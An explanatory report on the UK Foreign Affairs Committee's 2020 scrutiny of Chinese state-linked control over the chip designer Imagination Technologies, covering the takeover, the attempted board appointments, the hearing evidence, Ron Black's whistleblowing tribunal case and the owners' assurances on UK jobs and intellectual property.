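# The UK Foreign Affairs Committee's 2020 scrutiny of Imagination Technologies' Chinese ownership

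## The takeover, the board proposal and the start of the inquiry

Imagination Technologies is a British company that designs graphics processors and licenses the designs to chip makers. Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm backed by Chinese state money, bought the company in November 2017 for about £550 million. In the spring of 2020 the leading investor in that purchase, the Chinese state-owned China Reform Holdings Corporation (China Reform), tried to put four new directors on Imagination's board. Senior executives resigned and ministers demanded an explanation. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Foreign Office, opened an inquiry under its chair, the Conservative MP Tom Tugendhat. The dispute was about who really controlled Imagination, how far its owners' promises to stay in the UK could be relied on, and whether the government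 had been too passive about such acquisitions.

### The company and its largest customer

Imagination has its headquarters at Kings Langley in Hertfordshire. It designs blocks of circuitry that other companies build into their chips, but makes no chips itself. Its main designs are for graphics processing units (GPUs), which draw images on a screen and now also do much of the arithmetic in artificial intelligence. When the company accepted Canyon Bridge's offer, Imagination Technologies (2017) described three product lines: PowerVR for graphics, MIPS for general-purpose processors and Ensigma for wireless connections.

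Imagination sells intellectual property (IP), meaning its designs and the patents and know-how behind them. A licence lets a customer use a design in return for fees and royalties. Apple, for instance, paid a small royalty on every graphics chip in an iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch, according to DW's *Apple deals blow to Imagination*. In 2020, MPs were worried about technology transfers, in which the customer also gets the source code and the knowledge to change and develop the design for itself.

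Apple paid Imagination £60.7 million in the year to April 2016, half of the company's revenue, Fortune (2017) reported. According to Imagination Technologies' stock exchange notice *Discussions with Apple regarding license agreement* (2017), this income carried minimal direct costs, so losing it would reduce profit by nearly the full amount. The company expected about £65 million from Apple in the year to April 2017. Its adjusted operating profit that year was £29.2 million, so on those figures it would have made a loss without Apple.

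Imagination issued a notice on 3 April 2017 because Apple had just told it that new Apple products would stop using its designs within 15 months to two years. Imagination said it doubted that anyone could design a GPU from scratch without infringing its patents. Its shares fell by 69 per cent. In May the board put MIPS and Ensigma up for sale, and on 22 June it began a formal sale of the whole company.

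### Canyon Bridge and the Lattice decision

The winning bidder was a private equity fund, which pools investors' money to buy companies. Formally, a fund's general partner manages the money and makes all the decisions, however small its own stake, while the limited partners supply the money and have no say in management. The general partner of the fund that bought Imagination was Canyon Bridge Capital Partners, then based in Palo Alto, California. The fund's first limited partner was Yitai Capital, which had committed about $1.5 billion and which the buyers themselves described as a Chinese state-owned enterprise. China Reform was further up the chain, behind Yitai. In 2020 people argued about whether the general partner made the decisions in practice as well as on paper.

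The United States had already blocked Canyon Bridge from buying a chip company. Canyon Bridge's first announced deal was a $1.3 billion bid for Lattice Semiconductor, an Oregon company whose chips customers can reprogram for different uses. The bid went to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that reviews foreign acquisitions for national security risk. Canyon Bridge and Lattice spent eight months trying to win its approval and, according to Fortune's *Trump Just Blocked a Chinese Firm From Buying U.S. Chipmaker Lattice* (2017), Canyon Bridge offered to double Lattice's workforce. Lattice Semiconductor (2017) later explained that the companies and CFIUS could not agree on safeguards, and that CFIUS referred the case to the President. Donald Trump prohibited the purchase on 13 September 2017. In *CFIUS*, the lawyers Jalinous, Mildorf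 and Schomig (2017) counted it as only the fourth deal that a US president had blocked under the CFIUS statute.

The White House cited the possible transfer of intellectual property to the foreign buyer, the Chinese government's role in supporting the deal, the importance of semiconductor supply integrity to the US government, and the US government's use of Lattice's products. The last concern was particular to Lattice, but those about intellectual property and Chinese state backing applied equally to Imagination, whose only product is intellectual property.

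Nine days later Canyon Bridge and Imagination announced their deal, at 182 pence a share, 41.6 per cent above that day's price. The buyer was Canyon Bridge Fund I, using money from its limited partner, Yitai. Trump's order had named both (White House, 2017). The buyer agreed to pay Imagination about £13.8 million if the deal failed because a regulator did not consent. The parties had also arranged to sell MIPS separately to Tallwood, an American firm, for $65 million. Meyer (2017), in *Spurned Apple Supplier Imagination Finds a China-Backed Buyer*, noted that this made American intervention less likely and left the matter to British regulators.

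The British authorities allowed the takeover. Shareholders approved the sale with 99.62 per cent in favour, and it took effect on 2 November 2017, as Canyon Bridge (2017) announced the next day. Ray Bingham, a co-founder and partner of Canyon Bridge, became Imagination's executive chairman. Canyon Bridge later moved its base to the Cayman Islands. Judging by Trump's order, it already had one company there in 2017.

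### Four nominees and a cancelled meeting

Ron Black, an American executive with a record of turning companies round, became Imagination's chief executive around the start of 2019 and won back Apple's business with a new licence agreement. At a hearing on 5 May 2020, recorded in the Foreign Affairs Committee's *The FCO’s role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020), Bingham told MPs that China Reform had argued since the autumn of 2019 that it could help Imagination more in China if it were closer to the board. He said it then suggested four new directors, three from China Reform's group and an Australian citizen from outside it.

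In May the board consisted of Bingham and the two other Canyon Bridge partners. If it had the same members in early April, four new directors would have outvoted them, although only three of the seven directors would have been China Reform's own people.

News of the plan reached Parliament before the board could vote. On 3 April the chairs of four committees (foreign affairs, defence, business, and culture) wrote jointly to the Prime Minister, Boris Johnson. An emergency board meeting was due on Tuesday 7 April, the Foreign Affairs Committee (2020) and its three partners warned, and they asked the government to do five things urgently:

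- question Imagination's management about the board changes and investigate what the new board planned for the company;
- have GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, assess the national security implications;
- learn from American counterparts in CFIUS what they knew about China Reform and its investments;
- seek assurances that Imagination would stay a UK company and keep working in the UK;
- tell Parliament whether ministers were considering their legal powers to intervene.

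According to the letter, the chairs had heard that in 2017 the government assured Imagination that its new owner was an American firm and that China Reform would remain a passive investor. This is odd, because one would expect the buyer to give such assurances to the government. Six days later, Tugendhat asked ministers whether they had received any.

Black resigned on Monday 6 April and coordinated the resignations of colleagues, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others* (2026), a ruling on compensation in the case he later brought. He wrote in a letter to staff that the assurances about a passive investor had "proven to not be the case", according to Industry Europe's *UK launches inquiry into possible Chinese asset stripping*, which cited the Financial Times. John Rayfield, the chief technical officer, also resigned that day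 because, he told MPs, selling designs in the United States would have become very difficult with those directors in place. Steve Evans, the chief product officer, refused to work for a company "effectively controlled by the Chinese government", according to Sky News, quoted in Clarke's *Imagination’s senior executives quit over potential Chinese coup*. Clarke also reported that CFIUS had begun its own urgent inquiry into Canyon Bridge.

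The board meeting did not go ahead, but it is unclear exactly when it was called off. Tugendhat later said that China Reform backed down about 24 hours before the meeting, after the plan had become public and the British government had objected. Bingham would not confirm that. Tugendhat's own letters do not establish the timing either, since he still described the meeting as "imminent" on 7 April and as postponed on 8 April.

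It is also unclear why the appointments were withdrawn. Oliver Dowden, the Culture Secretary, had demanded a meeting with Bingham, and Sir Hossein Yassaie, who had run Imagination until 2016, credited the government with stopping the appointments. Bingham said that advice from managers and lawyers had counted as well as ministers' views. When MPs asked Rayfield whether his resignation had caused the withdrawal, he said that too much had happened at once to tell. That seems the fairest reading, because ministers and executives opposed the appointments within days of each other and nobody has separated the two effects.

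### The inquiry and its limits

On 7 April the committee launched an inquiry into the Foreign Office's role in blocking foreign "asset stripping", the purchase of a company to remove or sell off its valuable parts. A select committee can gather written evidence, question witnesses in public and publish reports, to which the government replies, but it cannot block a takeover, veto a director or order a minister to act.

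The committee also has limited power to make witnesses answer. At the May hearing, Black twice declined to answer, citing his contract with Imagination, and Rayfield did the same on several points. Bingham acknowledged that parliamentary privilege protected Black from legal action over his evidence, but said he had no authority to release Black from the contract because there had been no time to assemble the board. The committee therefore could not get Black and Rayfield, who had both resigned over the proposal, to tell it what they knew about any plan to move work to China.

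Tugendhat justified a foreign affairs inquiry into a company's board by arguing that control over technology had become a form of international power. "Whoever writes the code, writes the rules for the world," he told the BBC, as reported in City A.M.'s *China ‘using Covid cover’ to seize control of Imagination Technologies*. He also feared that Imagination's technology could help someone refine "backdoors", hidden ways into important digital networks, according to The Financial Express' *British MPs summon Chinese firm over security concerns*. The case for treating this as foreign policy is reasonable, but it gave the inquiry an awkward target, because the Culture department was handling the case and the decisions that mattered in April lay with other departments. The committee partly made up for this by inviting the chairs of other committees, including defence and science, to join the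 hearing.

### The letters and Black's dismissal

Tugendhat sent four letters over three days. In the first, to Black on 7 April, he asked seven questions (Tugendhat, 2020), including what the owners had promised in 2017 about ownership and control, and what the new directors were for. He also asked whether Black knew of plans to move parts of the business or its intellectual property abroad, whether Black had warned the government, and what the government had said.

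Tugendhat wrote to Black again on 8 April, this time about security. He asked whether Imagination had technology that could detect cyber threats or be used against British cyber security, and whether the investors knew of it. He also asked whether Canyon Bridge or China Reform had tried to stall or redirect development programmes, or to influence what the company told the committee.

Tugendhat's letter to Bingham on the same day raised many of the same points as the first one to Black. He also asked what "offers, inducements or arrangements" the owners had made to current and recently departed executives. He called China Reform the "ultimate owners" of Canyon Bridge, a description that Bingham rejected. He addressed the letter to an office in Beijing, five days after he and his fellow chairs had described Canyon Bridge to the Prime Minister as a US-based firm.

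Tugendhat sent his longest list of questions, eleven in all, to Dowden on 9 April. The Culture Secretary had sent the committee an update on 6 April and had also told the MP David Davis that a National Security and Investment Bill would bring further powers, as The Register (2020) reported. Because that bill was not yet law, Tugendhat pressed him on the Enterprise Act 2002, which let ministers intervene in mergers on limited public-interest grounds. In several questions he looked for a way to reopen a purchase that had closed more than two years earlier. He asked whether appointing four new directors would count as a change of control under the Act, and whether it would count if China Reform brought about Black's replacement as chief executive. He also asked whether moving patents overseas would breach the 2017 assurances and let the government revisit its permission, and whether anyone had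 looked at export licences for technology with military uses.

After Black resigned, the directors agreed orally, through Bingham, that he could withdraw his resignation. They told staff that it was business as usual and put out a press release. Black spent 7 and 8 April asking for written confirmation, and the tribunal found that the three directors used that time to reconsider. On 10 April Bingham telephoned Black and dismissed him with immediate effect, saying only that it was in the company's best interests. Bingham became acting chief executive. Press reports at the time said that Black had stepped down, which the tribunal's account contradicts. The tribunal later held that his whistleblowing was the main reason for the dismissal.

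The committee published the first letter to Black on the day he received it. UK Parliament's *The FCDO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK*, the inquiry's publication list, shows that the other letters, including the appeal to the Prime Minister, were not released until the evening of 11 April, the day after the dismissal.

Two days later, Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020), the three Canyon Bridge partners, replied that the board changes had been dropped and that this would have dealt with many of the committee's points. In a statement of 1 May, which BATTLESPACE Updates' *Parliamentary Questions* (2020) reprinted, Tugendhat still questioned the motive behind the failed appointments and complained that the government had done too little as other countries bought British technology firms. The committee called Bingham, Black, Rayfield and Yassaie to give evidence by video link on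 5 May.

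## Did the Chinese state investor control Imagination?

### The hearing of 5 May 2020

The Foreign Affairs Committee questioned its four witnesses together in one afternoon session, with Bingham joining from California. The chairs of four other committees helped Tugendhat and his colleagues question them: Greg Clark (science and technology), Tobias Ellwood (defence), Meg Hillier (public accounts) and Mark Pawsey (business, as acting chair). Nobody from China Reform or the government gave evidence that day.

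MPs spent the first 23 of their 109 questions on technology and the law before turning to who ran Imagination. Three of the four witnesses could tell them little. Yassaie had left before the takeover, Black had lost his job 25 days before the hearing, and Rayfield was still serving six months' notice under Bingham. Bingham was the only witness who knew the investors first-hand and was willing to talk about them, but he also had the most to lose from the answer.

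Bingham and Tugendhat also meant different things by control. Bingham meant the legal right to choose directors and take decisions, while Tugendhat meant the power to get one's way, with or without that right. They could therefore agree on most of the facts and still reach opposite conclusions.

### Bingham's case

Bingham first argued that Canyon Bridge belonged to its three partners, two Americans and a Taiwanese lawyer, and that the Chinese investors were only limited partners. He accepted that a big investor might have a louder voice than others. But he said that directors had a duty to put Imagination first, and that every board he had sat on listened to its investors without taking orders from them.

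Bingham also said that since Canyon Bridge was founded in late 2016, China Reform's questions had been almost entirely about financial results and staff. It asked whether Imagination was hiring and keeping the right people, widening its margins and raising enough revenue to pay for research, which consumed more than 80 per cent of that revenue. He said the investors had made introductions in China and explained how business worked there, but he knew of no case in which they had taken a decision that belonged to managers or the board. He expected to sell the company or float it on the stock market at a profit, as any private equity fund would.

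His best evidence was that the four nominations failed. If China Reform had been in charge, one would expect its nominees to have joined the board. He likened China Reform to activist shareholders in the United States and called its nominees credible, some with experience at Western firms such as Goldman Sachs. Canyon Bridge had listened, taken advice and decided against them.

### Tugendhat's case

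Tugendhat asked what share of the fund China Reform provided, and Bingham answered 99 per cent. Tugendhat compared this with his own pension savings, which made up far less than 1 per cent of any fund and gave him almost no influence. He argued that someone who supplied 99 per cent was "limited" only in the legal sense.

Near the end of the session he asked what else Canyon Bridge owned. Bingham named one other investment, a stake of much less than 10 per cent in a start-up, and said Imagination made up 95 per cent of the total value. Nearly all the money came from one source. Tugendhat told Bingham that Canyon Bridge would make a very useful "cut-out", a go-between that hides who is really acting, for a Chinese state company that wanted to take over a British one. Bingham said he did not know the phrase.

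Tugendhat also pressed Bingham on where the nominations came from. Bingham conceded that China Reform had strongly encouraged the appointments and that "the initiative was certainly theirs". Tugendhat found this hard to reconcile with the claim that the investor had no influence. Bingham replied that the partners listened to China Reform but made the decision themselves.

The withdrawal of the nominees is weaker evidence of independence than Bingham suggested. He said both that the Canyon Bridge partners decided to withdraw the names, which showed that they were "fully in charge", and that China Reform was gracious enough to withdraw them and agreed to stand down. If the partners could simply refuse, they did not need China Reform's agreement. Hillier also established that people whom Canyon Bridge consulted before the plan leaked had already raised concerns, yet the plan had still not been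 dropped when the four committee chairs wrote to the Prime Minister on 3 April. The episode therefore shows that the partners could resist their investors when ministers, managers and lawyers all opposed the idea, but it is little evidence of what they would have done without that support.

Tugendhat's argument was also incomplete. Providing a large share of the money does not by itself give an investor a vote, so he needed to show how the money gave the investor control. The relevant document was the agreement between Canyon Bridge and its investors, but nobody at the hearing asked whether it let the investors dismiss the manager, refuse further funds or stop paying its fees.

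Other MPs worried about the Chinese state rather than China Reform as a business. Alicia Kearns, a Conservative member of the committee, pointed to China's intelligence law, which requires companies to give the government information on request. On that view, the commercial tone of past meetings offers limited reassurance, because the state could ask for something else later. Stewart McDonald of the Scottish National Party asked how Imagination would keep people acting for a foreign state off its board. Bingham described interviews, a detailed questionnaire and a yearly signed statement of independence. As a last resort, Canyon Bridge could remove a director, but this safeguard depends on Canyon Bridge itself being independent, which was in dispute.

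Bingham said he had no reason to think the Chinese state had targeted Imagination. But he did not find the MPs' suspicion strange, given what had happened in "many other situations".

### The correction from 99 to 35 per cent

Imagination later wrote to the committee to correct Bingham's figure. The 99 per cent belonged to a different company further down the chain of ownership, it explained, and the figure for China Reform should have been 35 per cent. Its letter, together with the Imagination Technologies takeover announcement of 2017, gives the following chain:

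| Holder | Holding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| China Reform | China Venture Capital Fund Corporation (CVC) | 35.29% |
| Four other Chinese investors | CVC | 64.71% |
| CVC | Yitai Capital, Hong Kong | 100% |
| Yitai Capital | Canyon Bridge Fund I | 99% |
| Canyon Bridge Capital Partners | Canyon Bridge Fund I | 1% |
| Canyon Bridge Fund I | Imagination, through a company formed for the purchase | 100% |

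China Reform's indirect share of the fund was therefore 35.29 per cent of 99 per cent, or about 34.9 per cent. Bingham had repeatedly called China Reform a limited partner in the fund, but the only limited partner was Yitai, and China Reform was two companies removed from Yitai in the ownership chain. He had also called Canyon Bridge the sole owner of Imagination, but strictly the fund owned Imagination, and Canyon Bridge managed the fund and held 1 per cent of it.

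The correction weakens one part of Tugendhat's case. China Reform held 35 per cent of CVC, so it could not outvote the other four investors or direct Yitai through its shareholding alone. It was the largest investor, and Bingham described it as the leading one. It is unclear whether the others usually followed it, although Bingham once said that China Reform "and other partners" had pressed for the new directors.

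The broader point, that the money came from the Chinese state, holds whichever Chinese institution supplied most of it. The 99 per cent holder was Yitai, which Imagination's takeover documents had called a Chinese state-owned enterprise. The Asia Times reported at the time that Canyon Bridge's founding capital came from China's central government. Datenna (2022), a firm that sells data on Chinese companies, classed CVC as a state-owned investment vehicle and traced China Reform to the State Council, China's cabinet. CVC's other investors included two companies in the group of China Construction Bank, a big state bank.

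Imagination was right that China Reform did not hold 99 per cent of the fund, but a company that Imagination itself called state-owned held that share.

### Why Black and Rayfield would not answer

The contracts that kept Black and Rayfield silent also stopped MPs from testing Bingham's account of control. Rayfield cited confidentiality when McDonald asked him how far the Chinese government or the Communist Party influenced or controlled the company. As an employee bound by a contract, with his boss on the same call, he might have refused to answer even if they had no influence or control.

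One of the questions Black refused to answer was what he had told the government before the attempted appointments. Bingham said he would be happy for Black to answer it. Black asked whether this released him from his duties of non-disclosure and non-disparagement (a promise not to criticise the company). Bingham then drew back, saying that Black's lawyer had raised the matter only the night before.

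Black had more legal protection than this exchange suggested. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 prevents the courts from questioning what people say in parliamentary proceedings, including as select committee witnesses, so Imagination could not have won damages from him for breaking a confidentiality clause in his answers. The Commons can also treat retaliation against a witness as contempt, and the Witnesses (Public Inquiries) Protection Act 1892 makes it an offence to punish someone for evidence given in good faith to a parliamentary committee.

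Parliamentary privilege does not, however, release anyone from a contract, and it would not have covered Black if he had repeated his answers outside Parliament. He was in dispute with his former employer, so he had reason to be cautious. Tugendhat treated the clause as a contractual matter between Black and Bingham and moved on without telling Black that no court could penalise him for answering. That seems a missed opportunity, since Black was the witness best able to contradict Bingham.

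### Black's tribunal case

Black brought an employment tribunal claim against Imagination, the three Canyon Bridge partners and IMG Technologies LLC. British law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing if they reasonably believe that the report is in the public interest. These reports are called "protected disclosures", and a dismissal is automatically unfair if one is the main reason for it.

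The tribunal found in Black's favour on 5 December 2024 and issued a redacted judgment on 13 January 2025. *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal* (Lennox, 2024) reports the tribunal's ruling that Imagination unfairly sacked Black after he warned of the risks of moving its headquarters to China in return for investment. *Imagination CEO to retire, China tribunal reports* (Flaherty) says Black's disclosures also covered possible concerns about Kuo. The tribunal also thought Black would probably have left anyway because of his serious strategic differences with some directors.

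The Employment Tribunals' (2026) written reasons on compensation, issued in March, bear more directly on control. The three-member panel confirmed that the disclosures were the main reason for the dismissal and described how the directors reached their decision. Kuo had wanted to remove Black for some time, at least partly because of what Black had disclosed about him. Kao had lost faith in Black over his dealings with the senior managers. Bingham had been willing to keep Black, but he misjudged his colleagues and had to join them to hold the board together and "due to pressure from China Reform".

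This finding is hard to reconcile with what Bingham told MPs. Less than four weeks after the dismissal, he said he knew of no case in which the investors had intervened in board decisions. When Tugendhat asked whether they had expressed a view on the choice of chief executive, he answered "not as yet". He may have been thinking only of Black's successor, and putting pressure on a director is not the same as making the decision for him. Still, removing a chief executive is one of the most important decisions a board can make, and the tribunal found that China Reform's wishes had influenced the chairman who carried it out.

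The tribunal's finding rules out the view that China Reform was a passive investor, but it does not establish control in Tugendhat's sense. The tribunal did not describe what the pressure consisted of, and Kuo and Kao had their own reasons for wanting Black out. With two of the three directors against him, Black might have lost his job even if China Reform had not intervened. The tribunal was also deciding an employment claim, so it did not need to rule on who controlled Imagination.

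The tribunal accepted part of the respondents' case. The directors regarded Black as disloyal. He had coordinated the resignations, brought the company bad publicity and exposed it to outside scrutiny. The tribunal treated this conduct as a secondary reason for the dismissal, held Black 20 per cent responsible, and concluded that he would have gone within six months anyway. But it noted that Bingham had initially been willing to keep him, which suggested that his conduct was not serious enough to be the main reason.

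The respondents' case was weakest on procedure. They admitted that they had held no investigation, disciplinary hearing or appeal, and argued that the standard code on dismissals did not suit someone as senior as Black. The panel called that argument a fundamental misunderstanding and raised his compensation by 25 per cent, the maximum. Where both adjustments applied, the increase exactly offset the 20 per cent reduction.

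In its judgment of 26 January, the Employment Tribunals (2026) awarded Black $1,997,257, after the two sides had agreed on exchange rates and tax. The largest items were:

- $708,549 for six months' lost earnings and a year's pay in lieu of notice;
- $583,333 for bonuses he might have received, including a one-in-three chance of $1 million for the Apple deal, which Bingham had praised as "masterful" at the 2020 hearing;
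- £50,500 for the effect on him of his wife's dismissal, since she also worked for Imagination and lost her job because of her relationship with him.

Black estimated his total losses at $257 million, so he received less than 1 per cent of what he sought. The award was small because of the six-month limit, and it does not suggest that the panel doubted his account of why he lost his job.

### What Black said in 2026

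Black gave Parliament a much fuller account on 19 May 2026, as a witness for the Business and Trade Committee's *China and the UK economy* (2026). He said he had brought the tribunal claim mainly to make confidential information public. His evidence on China Reform is his own testimony, and the tribunal's reasons on compensation contain neither of his two main allegations about it.

One allegation is that Canyon Bridge's investors used management fees to put pressure on the firm. This would explain how their money gave them power over it, which Tugendhat's argument had not done. Private equity managers typically charge investors about 2 per cent a year of the money committed, plus a fifth of the profits. On Black's illustrative figure of $1 billion, a firm of three partners would receive $20 million a year. An ordinary fund has many investors, so no single one can threaten the manager's income,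 but Canyon Bridge depended on one source for almost all of its income. According to Black, the investors "would just turn off the management fees when they wanted something different".

If that is true, a limited partner with no vote could still make it very expensive to ignore its wishes. The structure Black described matches what Bingham and Imagination had told MPs in 2020, except that Black left out the small stake in a start-up. This match doesn't show whether anyone stopped the fees. For now the claim rests on Black's word, though payment records or the fund agreement could settle it.

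Black also alleged that China Reform arranged to meet him alone in a Beijing teahouse, late on a Sunday night. He found this odd because a chief executive would normally see limited partners about once a year, with the fund's managers present. He said they asked him to work for them directly, to move the technology and the British engineers' knowledge to engineers in China, and then to lay off the British engineers. He said they told him he would make a lot of money. Black said he refused on national security grounds, and that his refusal led to the attempt to take over the board.

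Black's explanation of the four nominees is very different from Bingham's, which was that China Reform simply wanted to help more in the Chinese market. Bingham told MPs that his own dealings with China Reform had been "completely, totally on a commercial and business basis". That does not rebut Black's account, in which nobody from Canyon Bridge was present. The two men could both be describing their own meetings accurately.

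There are reasons to take Black seriously. He said he had given the tribunal the same evidence about the teahouse, and by May 2026 the tribunal had fixed his compensation. But he had spent years in litigation against the company, he named no other witness to the meeting, and he did not tell MPs when it took place. Without a date, it is hard to check his claim that the refusal led to the nominations, which Bingham traced to discussions that began in the autumn of 2019.

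Liam Byrne, the Labour chair of the Business and Trade Committee, thought it "pretty clear" from the ownership structure alone that a controlling interest led back to SASAC, the agency that holds the Chinese state's shares in large companies. The structure does show where the money came from, but the best source of evidence on how the investors used their position would be the documents in Black's case. UK-China Transparency, a research group, applied for access to them, and the Employment Tribunals (2026) refused on 8 May to reconsider an earlier rejection. Judge Cowen accepted that she had been wrong to say the group had not narrowed its request. She still held that it wanted the documents for research into the Chinese Communist Party and had not shown that it needed them to understand the tribunal's decision.

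## What the owners promised about UK jobs, headquarters and intellectual property

Between the 2017 takeover and the May 2020 hearing, Canyon Bridge and Imagination gave assurances about the company's future in Britain at least six times. Nearly all of these assurances were about where the headquarters would be and where most of the staff would work. The owners promised much less about Imagination's designs and the know-how behind them, which MPs were also worried about.

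### The promises in date order

- 2017, to Karen Bradley, the Culture Secretary. Bingham later told the Foreign Affairs Committee that Canyon Bridge had promised to keep the headquarters and workforce in the UK, and to keep the UK as "the driving force" behind the company's technology.
- 10 April 2020, to the public. Imagination Technologies (2020) committed itself to increasing its investment in the UK, without giving an amount or a date.
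- 13 April 2020, to the committee. In a letter and factsheet, Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020) affirmed that most employees would stay in the UK under Canyon Bridge's ownership. They added that senior managers would go on working from the UK "in the foreseeable future".
- 17 April 2020, to Oliver Dowden, who by then held Bradley's post. On a conference call, Canyon Bridge said that the headquarters would stay in the UK and that it would keep talking to the government about board appointments, a source told Reuters (2020). According to *Imagination is off the hook* (2020), an anonymous source also told Reuters that most staff would remain and that investment in research and intellectual property would continue.
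- 30 April 2020, to the committee. Imagination said it might one day list its shares in London, New York or Shanghai but planned to keep its headquarters in the UK, according to Bloomberg's *U.K. Chip Designer Seeks to Appease Lawmakers About China Ties*. It also argued that moving its intellectual property abroad would be expensive and, since it could already license its designs anywhere, pointless.
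- 5 May 2020, to MPs at the hearing. Bingham said Canyon Bridge would consult Dowden's office about new independent directors, including who they were. He called the idea of moving the engineering elsewhere "unthinkable".

Bloomberg did not date the letter it described, but these points are not in the letter of 13 April, so they presumably come from the letter of 30 April. UK Parliament's list shows that the committee published that letter on 1 May.

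Bingham summarised the 2017 promises more than two years later, and his account may be incomplete. At the hearing, he did not mention another assurance reported in the trade press. According to *Imagination is off the hook*, Canyon Bridge told the government in 2017 that it would remain subject to US law. Peddie, a graphics industry analyst, writes that Theresa May's government approved the purchase on that basis. Canyon Bridge then moved to the Cayman Islands, which in Peddie's view took it out of US jurisdiction. If these reports are right, the owners had dropped one of their assurances before the 2020 dispute began, and none of the later promises listed above restored it.

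Bingham also implied that a promise to tell ministers about changes in governance dated from 2017, but he combined his commitments to Bradley and Dowden in one answer, so the date is uncertain. If it was 2017, Canyon Bridge came close to breaking that promise in April 2020. To his knowledge, nobody had discussed the four nominees with the government, although he had been advised that the company "probably should" report such a change.

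### The wording of the factsheet

The factsheet still has a heading for external lawyers' comments, so lawyers had probably reviewed it, and its wording is careful. The three partners said that Imagination "remains domiciled in the UK", which describes only the present. Their statement about senior management covered the "foreseeable future", a period with no fixed end.

The owners' firmest promise was to keep a majority of Imagination's employees in the UK, but only while Canyon Bridge owned the company. They did not commit to a specific number of jobs. Imagination then had about 850 staff, some 550 of them in the UK, so Canyon Bridge could have moved about 120 British jobs abroad, or cut nearly 250 outright, without breaking this promise.

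Five days before the factsheet, Tugendhat had asked Bingham what assurances he could give about retaining both jobs and intellectual property. In the factsheet, Bingham and his colleagues answered the part about jobs but did not promise to keep intellectual property in the UK.

They supported their case with figures on how they had treated the company so far:

- Canyon Bridge had lent Imagination $50 million, free of interest.
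- Headcount had been stable since 2017, with no redundancy programme after the takeover.
- Staff turnover had fallen from more than 20 per cent to under 10 per cent.
- Imagination spent $73 million on research and development in 2019, equal to 84 per cent of its revenue.
- It filed 304 patents that year, against 250 in 2017.

These figures are fair evidence that Canyon Bridge had not stripped the company by the spring of 2020. An owner intent on stripping it would probably not have lent it money and let it spend most of its revenue on research. But the number of patents or British employees does not show who else is learning to do the work. Research also took so much of the company's revenue that it needed its owners to keep funding it, and Bingham told MPs that it was still making a loss.

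None of the promises ruled out research in China. When the Conservative MP Royston Smith asked whether any operations had moved there, Bingham said no. He added that core research was not being done in China "at this time", though he supposed it could be at some point under a plan Black had been developing. Rayfield said there were plans to add engineers in both the UK and China.

### Pawsey's request for a legal undertaking

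Mark Pawsey, the acting chair of the business committee, told Bingham that Kraft had promised to keep factories open when it bought the chocolate maker Cadbury, and that Melrose had done the same when it bought the engineering group GKN. He said both companies closed plants immediately afterwards, and asked why MPs should trust a firm that held Imagination purely as an investment.

Bingham replied that Canyon Bridge had already kept its promise for almost three years. It had been two and a half, but that still set it apart from Pawsey's examples, in which the buyers broke their promises at once. Bingham also argued that an owner who broke up Imagination's group of engineers would destroy what it had paid for. The engineers were the company's assets, he said, with more than two thirds of them in the UK, and they came from over 40 countries to work alongside one another.

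That is a good reason to believe an owner who wants Imagination to prosper as it is. It is a weaker reason to believe an investor who might want to move the company's knowledge elsewhere, which is what the MPs feared. It also gives no assurance about the next owner, and Canyon Bridge intended to sell eventually.

Pawsey therefore asked whether Bingham would turn the commitment to a substantial UK presence into a legal undertaking. Bingham said it was something "we could consider affirming" in his talks with Dowden, which suggests that the earlier promises were not legally binding. Ministers had no clear power to impose conditions on a purchase that had closed in 2017, so they depended on what the owners would agree to.

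### How a licence can become a transfer

Black told MPs that a customer with only a licence finds it very hard to modify or improve the design. Speaking about the industry and not about Imagination, he described how a seller can turn a licence into a technology transfer in steps:

1. The seller licenses the design.
2. The customer asks for help with the source code, and the seller provides it for an extra fee under a separate agreement.
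3. The customer's engineers are not experts in the design, so the seller trains them under a third agreement.
4. Engineers who know critical parts of the design leave the seller and turn up at the customer.

Each step can look like ordinary business. The law may forbid the engineers in the last step from using what they learned in their old jobs, but an outsider can hardly check whether they do. Black proposed that managers work out what the customer really wants and refuse if necessary, because people can find a way around any fixed rule.

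Canyon Bridge could have kept every promise in the factsheet while all four steps took place. Imagination would still have had its headquarters in Hertfordshire and most of its staff in Britain, and a British company would still have owned the patents. Even a promise to keep the patents in the UK, which Tugendhat thought the 2017 assurances might contain, would have done little to prevent those steps. A patent publishes an invention and lets its owner stop others from using it, but it does not contain the unpublished knowledge that engineers need to develop a graphics processor. Imagination's argument that moving its intellectual property would be pointless supports the same conclusion, since a company that can license its designs anywhere can also share them from Kings Langley.

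Earlier in the hearing, Alicia Kearns had cited a 2019 survey by the European Chamber of Commerce in which over 20 per cent of businesses said they felt compelled to transfer technology to keep their access to the Chinese market. She asked Bingham whether Imagination had done so. Bingham said it had not, and added that in its business, technology was transferred simply by licensing it. That answer blurs the distinction between licensing technology and transferring it, which Yassaie called fundamental. Yassaie, who had no inside knowledge of the company after 2016, thought there had probably been no transfer so far, "but who knows about the future?"

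Meg Hillier asked what would stop a customer, or a state, that was prepared to break the law. Bingham said that the way Imagination licensed its designs made misuse very difficult, legally and technically. He said that many companies, some of them in China, had tried to copy the designs and most had struggled. He added that even Huawei still bought a very large majority of its chips from Western firms, though it would have liked to make its own.

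This answer is reasonable for theft by a customer who has only a licence, and Black agreed with that part of it. But it does not cover a seller who hands over the source code and trains the customer's staff. Bingham's point that the engineers are the real assets strengthens Black's warning, because a rival can acquire those assets by learning from the engineers or hiring them. Black alleged in 2026 that China Reform had asked him to arrange this.

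### Military uses of consumer designs

The risk matters more if the designs have uses beyond phones and televisions. Yassaie gave the example of driverless cars. He said the chips that detect pedestrians and steer the car are powerful and fully programmable, so someone could use the same technology for military targeting.

Bingham conceded to Hillier that Imagination had technologies, or its engineers could develop them, "which could be used in a bad way". He declined to give details at the hearing but offered to provide them in writing. He understood that in most cases such a use would take vast amounts of capital and time, and said Imagination had neither the money nor the wish to pursue it. This is a sound answer about Imagination's own plans, but a weak one about a state, which may have both the capital and the time.

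Export controls, which require companies to get a government licence to sell sensitive technology abroad, were also a weak check in 2020. Bingham said that Imagination's technology licences were for consumer products such as phones, tablets and games, and that with one small exception they had not needed export approval. Kearns replied that consumer technology is often the easiest way in for hostile states.

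### The record up to late 2026

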